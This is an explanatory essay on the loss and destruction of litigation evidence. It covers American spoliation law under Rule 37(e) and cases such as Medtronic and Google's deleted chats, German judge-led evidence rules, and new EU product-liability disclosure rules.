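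Other laws may require a company to keep the same records for longer. If a safety regulation required the valve maker to keep test reports for ten years and the company deleted them after three, it would have broken the regulation. The committee cautions that this would not by itself prove that the company breached its duty to preserve evidence for the lawsuit.

### What a litigation hold requires

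In a litigation hold, a company must turn off automatic deletion and tell employees to stop deleting records. It must also identify the people likely to have relevant records, check that they are complying, and add others to the hold as it learns more about the case.

The law requires parties to take reasonable steps to preserve evidence, not perfect ones. A company that loses its records because its computer room floods has not necessarily done anything wrong. Judges can also consider a party's resources and its experience with lawsuits, so they should expect more from a large company that is often in court than from an injured person who has never sued anyone.

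### How records disappear

Automatic deletion destroys evidence unless someone stops it. Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026) reports a July ruling against an insurer, Cincinnati, in a coverage dispute with its customer H.D. Smith. When Cincinnati had to search its employees' inboxes as well as its claims system, it said some files were no longer available. H.D. Smith argued that the insurer had intentionally let automatic deletion continue, and the court largely agreed.

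A federal court in Georgia ruled that a company cannot excuse the loss of evidence simply by pointing to its ordinary deletion schedule (Berman, 2026, *EEOC v. Mia Aesthetics Clinic ATL, LLC*). The court also held that deposition testimony is not an adequate replacement for records made at the time. For example, an engineer's memory of a 2019 pressure test would be a poor substitute for the recorded reading.

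People can also choose programs that erase their messages. In the WWE case, the controlling shareholder and senior officers received two hold notices. Tosch Hoggatt and colleagues report that the shareholder and officers allegedly kept using Signal, a messaging app, and changed its deletion settings several times, often around important events in the merger. Laster found that they had destroyed messages at least recklessly.

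Moving records to a new system can destroy them even when a hold is in force. The medical device maker Medtronic lost records this way, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's decision in *United States ex rel. Staggers v. Medtronic, Inc*. Two former sales representatives accused the company of causing doctors to bill Medicare for incontinence implants that patients did not need. Medtronic received the complaint in August 2016 and had placed 303 people under a litigation hold by the end of September.

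The company was then moving more than a billion emails from an archive that kept everything to a system that normally deleted email after two years. Its software flagged the account of each person under a legal hold, and flagged accounts kept all their mail. When a hold covered someone whose mail had already moved, technicians copied the rest from the old archive.

These precautions failed, and nobody noticed at the time. The company deleted certain accounts a few months after an employee left, and the technicians' tool could not find holds on people whose accounts no longer existed. When a lawsuit ended and its hold was lifted, the two-year limit applied again, and the system deleted older mail that another lawsuit might later need. The company shut down the old archive in February 2021.

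### How a loss comes to light

Medtronic discovered that it had lost emails in August 2021, when it first ran broad searches for the case. Twelve mailboxes were empty, and it later found gaps in eight more. The court had paused discovery for most of the preceding five years, so nobody had needed the emails. To catch such a failure in time, a company has to test its preservation while the lawsuit is dormant, for example by opening a few mailboxes that should contain emails.

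An opponent usually has to infer a loss from other records. If the valve maker's engineers received 300 emails from a colleague whose own mailbox is empty, somebody emptied it. Devices can keep logs of recordings that no longer exist, and outsiders may have copies of what was lost. Unlike the English rules, the federal rules do not generally require a party to account for missing documents, so an American plaintiff may have to ask about them in a deposition.

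### From a stolen jewel to Rule 37(e)

Lawyers trace the adverse inference to *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case of 1722. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn its value. The apprentice removed the stones, and the boy got back an empty setting. When he sued, the judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and proved otherwise. The goldsmith could end the inference by producing the jewel, but a party that has destroyed its documents has no such option.

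American courts later disagreed about whether the inference should also apply to careless losses. In *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge Financial* (2002), one side had failed to produce emails from backup tapes in time for trial. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that negligence could be enough because "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence" (quoted in Cleary Gottlieb, *Second Circuit Clarifies Spoliation Law in Hoffer v. Tellone*, 2025). According to Joseph's *Rule 37(e)* (2015), other courts that had accepted negligence included the First, Sixth and Ninth Circuits and, in at least one circumstance, the D.C. Circuit. Other courts required bad faith.

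In 2006 the committee had added a narrow protection for companies that lost data through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system. By 2015 it had concluded that this was inadequate, because companies that feared the strictest courts were spending too much on keeping data. According to *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024), an early draft of the new standard allowed the inference if a party had acted willfully or in bad faith and caused substantial prejudice. A Sedona Conference committee proposed requiring a specific intent to deprive the opponent of the evidence, and the rule makers adopted that approach. The rewritten Rule 37(e) took effect in December 2015.

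### The rule's conditions and its two tracks

A judge can penalize a loss under Rule 37(e) only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The lost information was electronic.
2. The party was involved in a lawsuit or anticipated one.
3. It should have preserved the information for that lawsuit.
4. It lost the information because it failed to take reasonable steps.
5. Further discovery cannot restore or replace the information.

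The judge can then follow either of two tracks.

| | Prejudice, Rule 37(e)(1) | Intent to deprive, Rule 37(e)(2) |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge must find | The loss harmed the other side's case | The party acted in order to keep the information from its opponent |
| What the judge may do | Only what is needed to cure the harm, such as excluding a particular piece of evidence or letting both sides tell the jury about the loss | Presume that the information was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment against the party |

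A judge cannot use the first track to reach the results of the second. Barring the valve maker from offering any evidence for its only defense, for example, would amount to deciding the case against it. The second track does not require a separate finding of prejudice, since a party that destroys evidence on purpose presumably does so because the evidence would have helped its opponent. Even when judges find intent, they can choose a milder measure.

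In April 2026 Magistrate Judge G. Michael Harvey applied these conditions to Medtronic one employee at a time. He held that the migration had been reasonable, given its size and the effort to copy the mail of people on hold. The plaintiffs therefore got no remedy for six employees whose mail the company had lost only because of the migration. One of them was a marketing director, Jason Christos, to whom a colleague had written in 2012 that sales representatives were "coercing patients who have had marginal results into implants." That email survived, but the plaintiffs got no remedy for the loss of anything Christos wrote about it afterward.

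Harvey then examined the plaintiffs' claim that Medtronic had put 14 employees on hold too late. He excused the delay for five, because the plaintiffs had not asked about Medicare reimbursement until 2019. He did not excuse it for the other nine, who included staff of a patient support program that the complaint had described. Medtronic said it learned of their importance from a request in May 2022, but the plaintiffs had made the same request in October 2016. Medtronic never put one employee, William Paul Harris, on hold, apparently because it confused him with a colleague named Paul T. Harris.

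Medtronic searched other people's mailboxes for copies of the missing emails. For Cindy Kent, a senior executive, it found 124,026 records, compared with more than 189,000 destroyed, though the plaintiffs said its method overcounted. Harvey concluded that at least some of the emails could not be replaced.

He found no intent to deprive, because he attributed the company's shifting explanations to incompetence and poor communication. To find prejudice, he required some proof that the lost emails would have helped the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs showed this for six of the nine employees, using surviving documents such as the email to Christos. Both sides may present evidence about those six to the jury, and Medtronic must pay some of the plaintiffs' costs of investigating the loss. ACEDS's *Why Every Litigator Should Read Staggers v. Medtronic* (2026) points out that fewer than 1 percent of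 federal civil cases reach a jury, so the payment may affect Medtronic more than the jury evidence.

### How courts find intent

The Second Circuit, which had decided *Residential Funding*, ended a decade of uncertainty with *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025). Richard Hoffer sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, alleging excessive force during an arrest. An officer testified that he had used his taser twice, but that the video of the first use "had somehow been overwritten." Hoffer's girlfriend testified that she had seen another officer with a USB drive and heard that officer say it showed everything the police had done and nothing Hoffer had done. The trial judge was not convinced that the first video had ever existed, found no evidence of intent, and refused to give the jury an adverse-inference instruction. The jury found for the officers.

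The appeals court upheld the refusal, holding that Rule 37(e) had displaced *Residential Funding* for electronic records and that losing evidence negligently, or even knowingly, is not enough for the severe measures. For example, an engineer who knows that a hold covers a folder but deletes it to free up space may not be trying to keep evidence from the plaintiff.

The Second Circuit required only a preponderance of the evidence to prove intent, meaning that intent is more likely than not. Some trial judges had required "clear and convincing" evidence because the penalties are so harsh, but a preponderance is the usual standard in civil cases, and intent is already hard to prove. The court also held that the trial judge may decide intent without leaving it to the jury.

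Parties rarely admit intent, so judges infer it from circumstances. Among these, Allman lists the timing and method of the deletion, the reason some evidence survived, and the lack of a credible explanation. In *Jones v. Riot Hospitality* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a former waitress's lawsuit against her employer as a sanction for failing to preserve text messages. According to ACEDS, the evidence of intent was entirely circumstantial. Messages from the critical period were missing, and she could not explain why. In *Gregory v. Montana* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reversed a sanction for a lost video because the trial judge had relied on a court's general power to punish misconduct instead of making the findings that Rule 37(e) requires.

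State courts can follow different rules. In the WWE case, recklessness was enough for Laster to presume several facts in the shareholders' favor, including that the controlling shareholder had chosen the buyer before the company began its official review. The defendants can rebut these presumptions only with clear and convincing evidence. German judges have a comparable power when a party destroys a document to keep it from an opponent.

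### Lost objects and hidden documents

Rule 37(e) does not cover the broken valve, because it is a physical object. If the valve maker carelessly scraps it, a federal court in New York can still apply *Residential Funding* and let the jury infer that the valve would have hurt the company's case. If the company carelessly deletes the only photographs of the valve, the court cannot let the jury draw that inference. The difference is hard to justify, since carelessness is equally weak evidence of what the valve or the photographs would have shown. Losing an object may be more suspicious, because people routinely delete files and seldom throw away a broken valve by accident, but a judge could consider that in each case.

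Other parts of Rule 37 deal with parties that keep documents but hide them. Florida Justice's *FRCP 37 Discovery Sanctions* lists penalties for disobeying an order to produce documents, including contempt and treating facts as proved. The text of these provisions does not require intent to deprive. A judge may still give the traditional instruction about evidence that a party has but chooses not to present at trial, which is close to what the judge did in *Armory*.

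A valve maker that hides the 20 damaging documents therefore risks severe penalties if it defies an order, and somebody may still find the documents. If it destroys every copy, the plaintiff has to prove the company's intent to obtain such penalties. The rule makes destruction safer than concealment for a company that can pass off the loss as carelessness.

### What a missing document proves

The committee justified the intent requirement by reasoning that people do not usually bother to destroy harmless documents, so deliberate destruction supports an adverse inference. Carelessness does not support the same inference, because a careless company may lose documents that would have helped it.

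Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, supports this. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a given valve report was adverse, before anyone considers that it is missing. Let a be the chance that the company would lose an adverse report and b the chance that it would lose any other. The chance that a missing report was adverse is

0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)

If the company is careless and loses 5 percent of all reports, a and b are both 0.05 and the answer is 0.015/0.05, or 30 percent, so the jury learns nothing about the contents from the loss. If the company also destroys adverse reports on purpose, losing half of them but still only 5 percent of the others, the answer is 0.15/0.185, or 81 percent.

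Judges usually cannot be certain which kind of company they are dealing with, though. Suppose a judge puts the chance that the loss was deliberate at 49 percent, and assumes that the company would deliberately destroy only adverse reports. The chance that the missing report was adverse is then 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.3, or about 64 percent. The judge must still refuse the inference, because intent is slightly less likely than not. On these assumptions, a missing report is more likely than not to have been adverse once the chance of deliberate destruction passes 29 percent.

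Careless losses may also include a disproportionate share of unfavorable evidence. A company might be slow to place certain people under a litigation hold because their files are embarrassing, even if no one decides to destroy anything. If that made it twice as likely to lose adverse reports as others, the chance that a lost report was adverse would rise from 30 to 46 percent. ACEDS advises plaintiffs to check whether the people left off a hold were senior or close to the alleged misconduct. Such a pattern could be evidence of intent, and would also show that the losses were not random.

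### Who should bear the risk of carelessness

When a document is gone, either the company or the plaintiff has to bear the uncertainty about what it contained. The Second Circuit's reason for its 2002 rule was that the company should bear it, because only the company could have prevented the loss. That reason does not depend on any of the probabilities above, so it applies even if the document was probably harmless.

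In the valve case, an adverse document is worth $3 million to the plaintiff, so a 30 percent chance of one is worth $900,000. If she gets no remedy for a careless loss, she loses that $900,000 through no fault of her own. If the jury presumes that the document was adverse, the company pays $3 million, which is $2.1 million more than the loss cost her on average. The committee objected to results like this and wrote that the inference may "tip the balance" in ways the lost information never would have. *Informing Juries About Spoliation* (2021) adds a related concern about what jurors do with such evidence, quoting an appeals court's remark that the judge "brands one party as a bad actor."

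The prejudice track allows something in between, if jurors hear about the loss and weigh it sensibly. But in Harvey's version of the test, the plaintiff needs some evidence that the lost documents would have helped her. The Medtronic plaintiffs had such evidence only because other people's emails survived. The more completely a company loses its records, the harder prejudice becomes to prove. The committee anticipated this problem and left judges free to decide who must prove prejudice, so a judge could ask a company that lost everything to show that the loss did no harm. That seems the fairest way to handle a careless loss, since it protects the plaintiff without assuming that the documents were probably bad for the company.

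### Whether the penalties deter

The inference also has to discourage deliberate destruction. Suppose the valve maker destroys the 20 documents and the court has a 20 percent chance of catching it. If the court does, the inference works perfectly and the company pays $5 million instead of $2 million. The company expects to pay 0.8 × $2 million + 0.2 × $5 million, or $2.6 million. Destroying the documents saves it $2.4 million on average, so this penalty does not deter it.

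To make destruction unprofitable, the court needs a further penalty for the company when it is caught. If p is the chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed

$3 million × (1 − p) / p

| Chance of being caught | Further penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $27 million |
| 20% | $12 million |
| 50% | $3 million |
| 80% | $750,000 |

"Caught" here must include proof of intent, because without it the company escapes the inference. If the plaintiff discovers the destruction 20 percent of the time but can prove intent in only half of those cases, the further penalty has to exceed $27 million. *Informing Juries About Spoliation* cites a 2019 estimate that courts denied severe sanctions in whole or in part in about 82 percent of cases. In many of those cases the evidence was probably lost innocently, so the figure does not show how often guilty parties escape, but it suggests that a company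 should not expect severe sanctions.

Few judges would impose a $12 million penalty on top of a $5 million award, and awards of legal fees are usually far smaller. Raising the chance of detection is more practical, since going from 20 to 50 percent cuts the necessary penalty by three quarters. Requiring the company to explain missing records would help, as would checking early that its litigation holds are working.

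The calculation treats the company as one person who cares only about money. A manager who orders the deletion saves money for the shareholders but may lose a career or face prosecution, and the technician who carries it out may refuse or report it. These risks probably deter more destruction than the inference does. They are weaker when the system deletes messages without anyone ordering it.

### Google's chats

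Google employees used the company's internal chat program every day, and it erased their messages after 24 hours unless they turned its "history" setting on. Google also trained them to "Communicate with Care". eDiscovery Today's *Google Sanctioned for Google Chat Spoliation* (2023) reprints a judge's finding that employees took the training seriously, and that some of them worried in writing about the risk of preserving chats that might be disclosed in litigation.

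When Google was sued, it put employees on litigation hold but let them decide which chats to keep. Judge James Donato in San Francisco was handling several cases over Google's app store, including one by Epic Games. After a hearing with witnesses, he examined Google's handling of the chats in Donato (2023), in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*. According to Courthouse News, he accepted that Google could choose any retention period for its chats, and asked only what it had done once it faced lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *Google Violated Order to Save Evidence, Antitrust Judge Says* (2023) reports that almost 360 employees had what Donato called "carte blanche" not to preserve their chats.

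According to Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, Google replied that it had taken reasonable steps, that the rule does not demand perfection, and that the plaintiffs had lost nothing important because they had a vast number of contracts, emails and presentations. The last argument was weak, since people who move a conversation from email to chat to avoid leaving a record will say things there that do not appear in their emails. At Donato's direction, Google produced about 52,271 more chats.

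Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats from its opponents. Winston & Strawn's *Ephemeral Messaging and Permanent Consequences* notes that Google had not checked whether employees preserved their chats. Donato awarded legal fees and postponed any other penalty until he could see the rest of the evidence. He later told the jury that it could infer that the lost chats were unfavorable to Google, instead of issuing a ruling that would have ended the case. In December 2023 the jury found for Epic, though nobody knows how much the instruction affected the verdict. In a later order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) described Google's failure to preserve the chats as willful.

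The Justice Department raised the same complaint in its case over Google's search engine, before Judge Amit Mehta in Washington. In *The United States' Reply in Support of Its Motion for Sanctions* (2023), the department said Google had deleted chats daily for nearly four years, including those of all 129 employees whose files mattered to the case. It quoted an Android executive who wrote that she discussed revenue-sharing contracts, which were central to the case, "all day" with chat history off.

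Google answered that the government should have noticed sooner. It pointed to letters it had sent to Texas investigators, a December 2021 filing by the plaintiffs in the Epic case, and its own public help pages. The Justice Department replied that Google had told it in 2019 that the company's legal hold suspended automatic deletion. It said Google had not disclosed its full chat policy until January 2023, including that turning history on mid-conversation did not save the earlier messages. It also argued that a party need not go to court at the first sign of a problem, and that the rule sets no deadline for a motion.

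Google had a point that the government could have noticed sooner, but that does not excuse Google. The government's own brief mentions earlier correspondence noting that Google collected only chats that employees had marked "on the record". A lawyer who read that might have asked what happened to the others, and asking then could have saved a year or more of chats. This is a reason for requesting parties to ask about chat settings at their first meeting. But if a company could defend itself by showing that its opponent was slow to notice, it would benefit from describing its systems vaguely.

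In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He declined to penalize Google for the chats because a sanction would not have changed his findings on liability, but he warned that the company might not be so lucky in another case. Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia reached a similar result in April 2025, in the government's case over Google's advertising technology. She wrote that Google's treatment of its chats and misuse of legal privilege might well deserve sanctions, but she had found it liable without needing an adverse inference.

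Mehta and Brinkema decided their cases without a jury, so they had less need of an instruction about missing evidence than Donato did. Their restraint still weakens deterrence. If judges skip the penalty whenever the surviving documents prove the case, a company that destroys evidence and loses anyway is no worse off than if it had kept everything, and it keeps the whole benefit when the destruction works.

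## Judge-led evidence gathering in civil-law countries

In German civil cases, the judge decides which disputed facts matter and which evidence to hear. Neither side goes through the other's files, so a company's lawyers rarely have to search 100,000 documents for an opponent. Much of continental Europe works similarly. These are *civil-law* countries, whose private law rests more on comprehensive codes than on past judgments. German law restricts the duty to produce documents very tightly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Discovery*.

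Suppose the valve bursts in a German factory and injures a worker, who sues the maker.

### From the complaint to the hearing

An American complaint can be fairly general because discovery will supply the details. The German claimant has to describe what happened in detail at the start and name the evidence for each fact the company may dispute. She might allege that the casting was too thin and offer as evidence the broken valve, a colleague who saw it burst, and an expert's examination.

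The company must then answer each allegation. Under § 138 of the German *Code of Civil Procedure* (2005), its statements must be complete and truthful, and the judge treats any fact it does not dispute as admitted. It can plead ignorance only about things it neither did nor observed, so it cannot plead ignorance of its own pressure test results.

This duty of truth forbids lies and, as lawyers usually read it, misleading half-truths. A deliberate lie can be attempted fraud. A company that knows its castings have cracked may not plead that they never crack, but if the worker never alleges earlier cracks, the company generally does not have to mention them. The English duty to disclose known adverse documents is broader because it applies even if the claimant has not guessed what they contain.

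Section 139, excerpted in *Legal Evidence in Germany*, requires the judge to discuss the facts with the parties, ask questions, and get them to fill in what is missing. A judge who reads that the casting was too thin may ask the company whether it tested that batch. But the judge may not add facts that neither side has raised.

Next the judge issues an order listing the disputed facts to be proved and the evidence the court will take on each. The judge questions the witnesses. Lawyers can add questions, but they usually ask few, partly because a long examination would imply that the judge had done the job badly. The court keeps a summary of the testimony instead of a full transcript. The court also chooses the expert. In the valve case the expert may matter more than any document, since an engineer who cuts open the broken valve might find the defect without seeing the company's files. The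 files matter more if the valve is too badly damaged to examine, or if the dispute is about what the company knew.

### Asking for a document the company holds

The worker can get a document from the company in two ways. One is a motion under § 421. According to the law firm Härting, § 424 requires her to identify the document, say which fact it would prove, describe its contents as fully as she can, and explain why she thinks the company has it. She also needs a legal right to see it. The country guide *Germany* lists the provisions that create such rights, including § 810 of the Civil Code, which covers documents that record a transaction between the two sides or that somebody wrote in her interest. The valve maker's internal test reports fit neither description. She could demand a report that the company had offered as evidence, but it will not offer the 20 damaging ones.

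The other way is an order under § 142. Since a reform took effect in 2002, a judge may order a party or an outsider to produce a document to which either side has referred. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that the judge can order this even if the party who wants the document has no separate right to it. The judge has discretion but may not use the order to help a party look for a case. Baker McKenzie adds that the fact in question must be disputed and relevant, and that a party with the burden of proof must set out its facts in enough detail without relying on the documents it wants.

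Judges therefore refuse what German lawyers call evidence by exploration. The table compares how four requests would probably fare.

| Request | American federal court | German court under § 142 |
|---|---|---|
| All tests of this valve model since 2015 | Probably specific enough | Refused as exploration |
| The report on the fourth test series, which the company cites in its answer | Allowed | The judge may order it |
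| The report on a March 2019 test in which, a former engineer says, 11 castings cracked | Allowed | The judge may order it |
| Records about a valve design the worker has never heard of | Only if a broader request happens to cover them | Refused |

### Making the better-informed side explain itself

If German courts applied these rules strictly, injured people would often lose because they could not describe what happened inside a factory. Judges have softened the rules in several ways. For example, a party may allege something it only suspects if it has a concrete reason for the suspicion.

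Judges may also require the opponent to explain, which lawyers call the *secondary burden of explanation*. This applies when the party that must prove a fact had no part in the events and cannot find out more, while the opponent knows the details and can reasonably be expected to give them. If the opponent then merely denies the allegation, the judge treats it as admitted under § 138.

A car buyer alleged that Volkswagen's management had known about the software that cheated emissions tests. Volkswagen denied it but did not explain who had decided to use the software. In 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Volkswagen had to explain, and treated the buyer's allegation as admitted, so the buyer did not need internal emails to prove it.

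The explanation can also help the worker obtain documents. If the valve maker has to describe how it tested the batch and mentions a report by its laboratory, she can refer to that report and ask for an order under § 142 to produce it. But the company writes the explanation itself, and nobody searches its files to check it.

Courts can also change who must prove what. In 1968, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a contaminated vaccine that had killed a farmer's chickens, and held that the manufacturer had to prove it was not at fault. German courts have often shifted the burden of proof in cases where an American court would order the company to produce documents. Shifting the burden costs much less than a search and gives the company a reason to look for favorable evidence, but it does little to reveal the unfavorable evidence.

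### When the company does not produce the document

If the company denies having a document that the worker has moved to see, the judge can question it about where the document went. If the company disobeys a production order, § 427 allows the judge to accept a copy that the worker supplies or, if there is none, to treat her account of the contents as proved. The judge may do the same after concluding that the company did not search carefully for the document. A party that disobeys a production order faces no fine or contempt proceedings.

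The strength of this penalty depends on how much the claimant knows. If she says that 11 castings cracked when the missing report recorded 30, the judge may find that 11 cracked. If she cannot say what the report contained, the judge has nothing to treat as proved.

Under Section 444, if a party gets rid of a document or makes it unusable in order to keep the opponent from using it, the judge may treat the opponent's account of the document as proved. The intent required is close to the American requirement of intent to deprive. German courts have gone beyond the text and can also make proof easier for the opponent when a party carelessly destroyed something it should have known would matter as evidence. In serious cases, they can reverse the burden of proof. A judge can therefore respond to carelessness without assuming that the document was unfavorable. American federal judges have less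 freedom to do this when emails are lost.

### Langbein's argument and the replies

In 1985 John Langbein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that American courts should learn from this system. He objected to letting lawyers gather the facts, because each side then collects evidence for its own purposes, prepares witnesses and hires experts who will support it. He did not object to lawyers arguing for their clients, which German lawyers also do.

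Langbein also objected to the division between discovery and trial. An American court hears all the evidence in one continuous trial, so the lawyers must prepare for everything that might come up. A German court holds a series of shorter hearings, and the judge can start with whatever might end the case. Langbein wrote approvingly that such a system "cannot distinguish between dress rehearsal and opening night", since the court can schedule another hearing if a surprise emerges.

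Suppose the valve maker claims the worker sued too late and has a 40 percent chance of being right. Evidence on that question costs €5,000, and evidence on the defect costs €60,000. If the parties prepare both, they spend €65,000. If the judge hears the timing question first, they spend €5,000 plus 0.6 × €60,000, or €41,000 on average. The real difference is smaller because American judges can also hear some questions early, though this is an exception to the normal order of a case.

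Langbein's argument relied on several safeguards against a lazy or biased judge, including promotion based on performance and an appeal court that could re-examine the facts. The 2002 reform narrowed the appeal court's power to do so.

Langbein's critics asked how he knew that the German method worked better. In 1988, Ronald Allen of Northwestern University and three co-authors questioned most of his claims. Their paper's title, as listed in the bibliography *German Law in English*, includes "a plea for more details and fewer generalities in comparative scholarship". Langbein replied the same year, and both sides restated their positions. In 1987, Samuel Gross of the University of Michigan had been willing to accept that German courts were more efficient in some ways, but he was not persuaded that they were more accurate. He also argued that inefficiency has some value, because expensive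 procedures discourage people from taking disputes to court.

The critics were right that Langbein showed how the German method could save money but did not measure whether it found the truth more often. His argument is also weakest for evidence that one side wants to hide, because the valve maker can still keep quiet about a report even if an independent judge has no reason to distort the facts.

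### What the numbers can show

According to the World Bank's *Doing Business 2020* report, enforcing a contract took about 500 days in Germany and cost about 14 percent of the claim. In the United States, it took about 440 days and cost about 30 percent.

The figures came from local experts' estimates for one hypothetical dispute between two businesses over a sale of goods. Such a dispute needs few documents from the other side, so the figures are weak evidence about product injury or cartel cases. The World Bank ended the reports in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries, though not for Germany or the United States.

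Other differences between the countries also affect cost. In Germany, the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs, up to limits that the law bases on the value of the claim. Juries do not decide civil cases, and public insurance pays for most treatment after an accident at work. A low German figure could reflect any of these differences, and no German survey measures lawyers' bills in the same way as the American surveys.

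No study measures accuracy directly, since that would require knowing the truth in many cases that courts in both countries had decided. Cost and duration can be misleading. If a German court quickly dismisses the worker's claim because she could not describe the cracked-valve reports, the case counts as fast and inexpensive in the statistics, even if the reports would have supported her.

### Where civil-law systems have imported disclosure

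German lawmakers have strengthened judges' power to order disclosure one field at a time. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, the Berlin law professor Gerhard Wagner (2026) lists special rights to evidence in cases about patents, trademarks, copyright, cartels and investor losses. In most of these fields the defendant holds the evidence. A patent holder can rarely see inside a rival's factory, and a customer overcharged by a cartel has no direct knowledge of its meetings.

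Wagner argues that this list makes no sense as a whole, because it gives a right to evidence to a company whose trademark was infringed but not to someone severely injured in a road accident. He calls the underlying ranking of claims absurd and wants a general right to evidence in all civil cases, with protection for confidential information and communications with lawyers.

The European Union drove much of this change. Its 2014 directive on competition damages, which member states had to write into national law, lets people who suffered losses from a cartel request specific evidence or narrowly defined categories of it. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, and the judge must keep the order proportionate. Allowing requests by category departs from German practice, because the claimant can ask for "records of price meetings in 2012" without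 knowing that any particular record exists.

As an exception, the directive bars courts from ever ordering disclosure of leniency statements, in which companies confess to taking part in a cartel so that they can receive a lower fine or none. Fewer companies would confess if customers could use those statements to sue. According to the European Parliament's summary, a claimant who suspects that a company has wrongly labeled a document as a leniency statement can ask the judge to read it and check that it qualifies, but no other party may see it. This resembles in camera review of a privilege claim.

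### The 2024 Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends disclosure to people injured by defective products. If the claimant presents facts and evidence that make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut the presumption, and the claimant must still prove the damage. Defendants can also demand evidence from claimants.

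The presumption does not require intent, so the worker would not have to show why the company kept a report back. It should also make open refusal pointless. On the earlier figures, the valve maker expects to pay $5 million if the 20 documents come out, and it would probably pay about as much if it refused and could not disprove the presumed defect. It can still save money by quietly leaving the documents out, as it can under the American rules. The directive applies only to evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it may not cover a report that the company has already destroyed. A German court would then have to rely on § 444 and the case law around it.

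The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. But its introduction excludes information from the definition, and Wagner concludes that a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice would not create liability under the directive, even if the user followed it and was injured. The Court of Justice of the European Union had reached a similar result for bad health advice in a newspaper. The directive could still help someone whose AI-controlled machine malfunctioned.

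The new rules apply to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. A correction published in May 2026 settled the date. If the valve maker sold its valve in 2025, the old law governs the worker's claim, no matter when she sues. The old and new rules will both be in use for about ten years, according to DLA Piper's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

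### Germany's version and the rest of the Union

Germany published its new Product Liability Act on October 27, 2026. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) describes two late changes by parliament. Courts can now also order disclosure from outsiders, such as suppliers and the authorities that monitor product safety. Wagner had thought such a power useful but doubted that the directive allowed national lawmakers to create it. Outsiders may refuse in order to protect trade secrets, and refusing does not create a presumption against the manufacturer.

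The other change protects the manufacturer's secrets. A court can appoint an expert to examine confidential material, such as source code or training data, and let only the lawyers on the other side see it. The judge then decides how much of the expert's report enters the case. The procedure comes from patent disputes in Düsseldorf. Wagner had wanted a stricter version in which the judge and a neutral expert could read the material but the opponent's lawyers might be excluded.

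The German chambers of commerce had objected to the disclosure rules as a whole, saying that they contradict basic principles of German procedure and invite exploratory requests (DIHK, 2026). Wagner replied to such warnings that the EU had already made the choice. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, proposed an explicit ban on fishing expeditions, but parliament did not adopt it.

The German government does not seem to expect many requests. Its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundestag, 2026), estimates that the disclosure rules will cost the courts about €35,000 a year and companies about €26,000. Reading the valve maker's old archive of 50,000 documents once, at $2 each, would cost more than both combined. Either judges will keep their orders very narrow or the estimate is far too low. A manufacturer may also have to compile existing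 information into a new document, which American rules generally do not require.

Other countries are behind. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), which does not yet count the German act, found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. The national versions also differ. Courts must presume a defect when a claimant shows that one is likely and faces "excessive" difficulty in proving it, but Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive".

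### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI. It would have added rights to evidence, and presumptions about causation, to national laws that require victims to prove fault. It could have covered losses outside product liability, such as those caused by discrimination in a hiring system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify European law.

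*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for AI liability rules to return, while the center-right argued that the EU's AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, who favors new rules, discusses the gaps left when the Commission dropped its liability plan. One difficulty is deciding who is responsible when several companies build, adapt and use the same system. Wagner thinks the Commission was right to drop the plan, which fits his preference for a general right to evidence that would also cover AI.

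Italy has acted alone, with a decree in force since September 30, 2026. It lets a judge order a party or an outsider to disclose an AI system's logs and its risk management and other technical documents, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. The claimant must first show that the claim is plausible, including the link between the system's output and the harm. If a party refuses without justification to disclose documents that the AI Act requires, the judge may treat the claimant's facts as admitted. An outsider who refuses faces a penalty of €1,500 to €10,000, which a large software supplier might prefer to pay rather than disclose the documents.

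### American requests for European documents

A German valve maker sued in an American court is subject to both systems. Under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, a court in one country can send a letter asking the authorities in another to collect evidence. The convention lets countries refuse requests for American-style pretrial discovery of documents. Germany refused them for decades, but since July 2022 it has accepted sufficiently specific ones.

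In *Aérospatiale* (1987), people injured in a plane crash in Iowa sued two French manufacturers, which argued that the plaintiffs had to request evidence through the Hague Evidence Convention. A French law also made it a crime to hand over documents for foreign lawsuits outside the convention. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the convention was optional. An American judge should weigh the interests of the other country but can order production under the ordinary federal rules, even if the company risks punishment at home.

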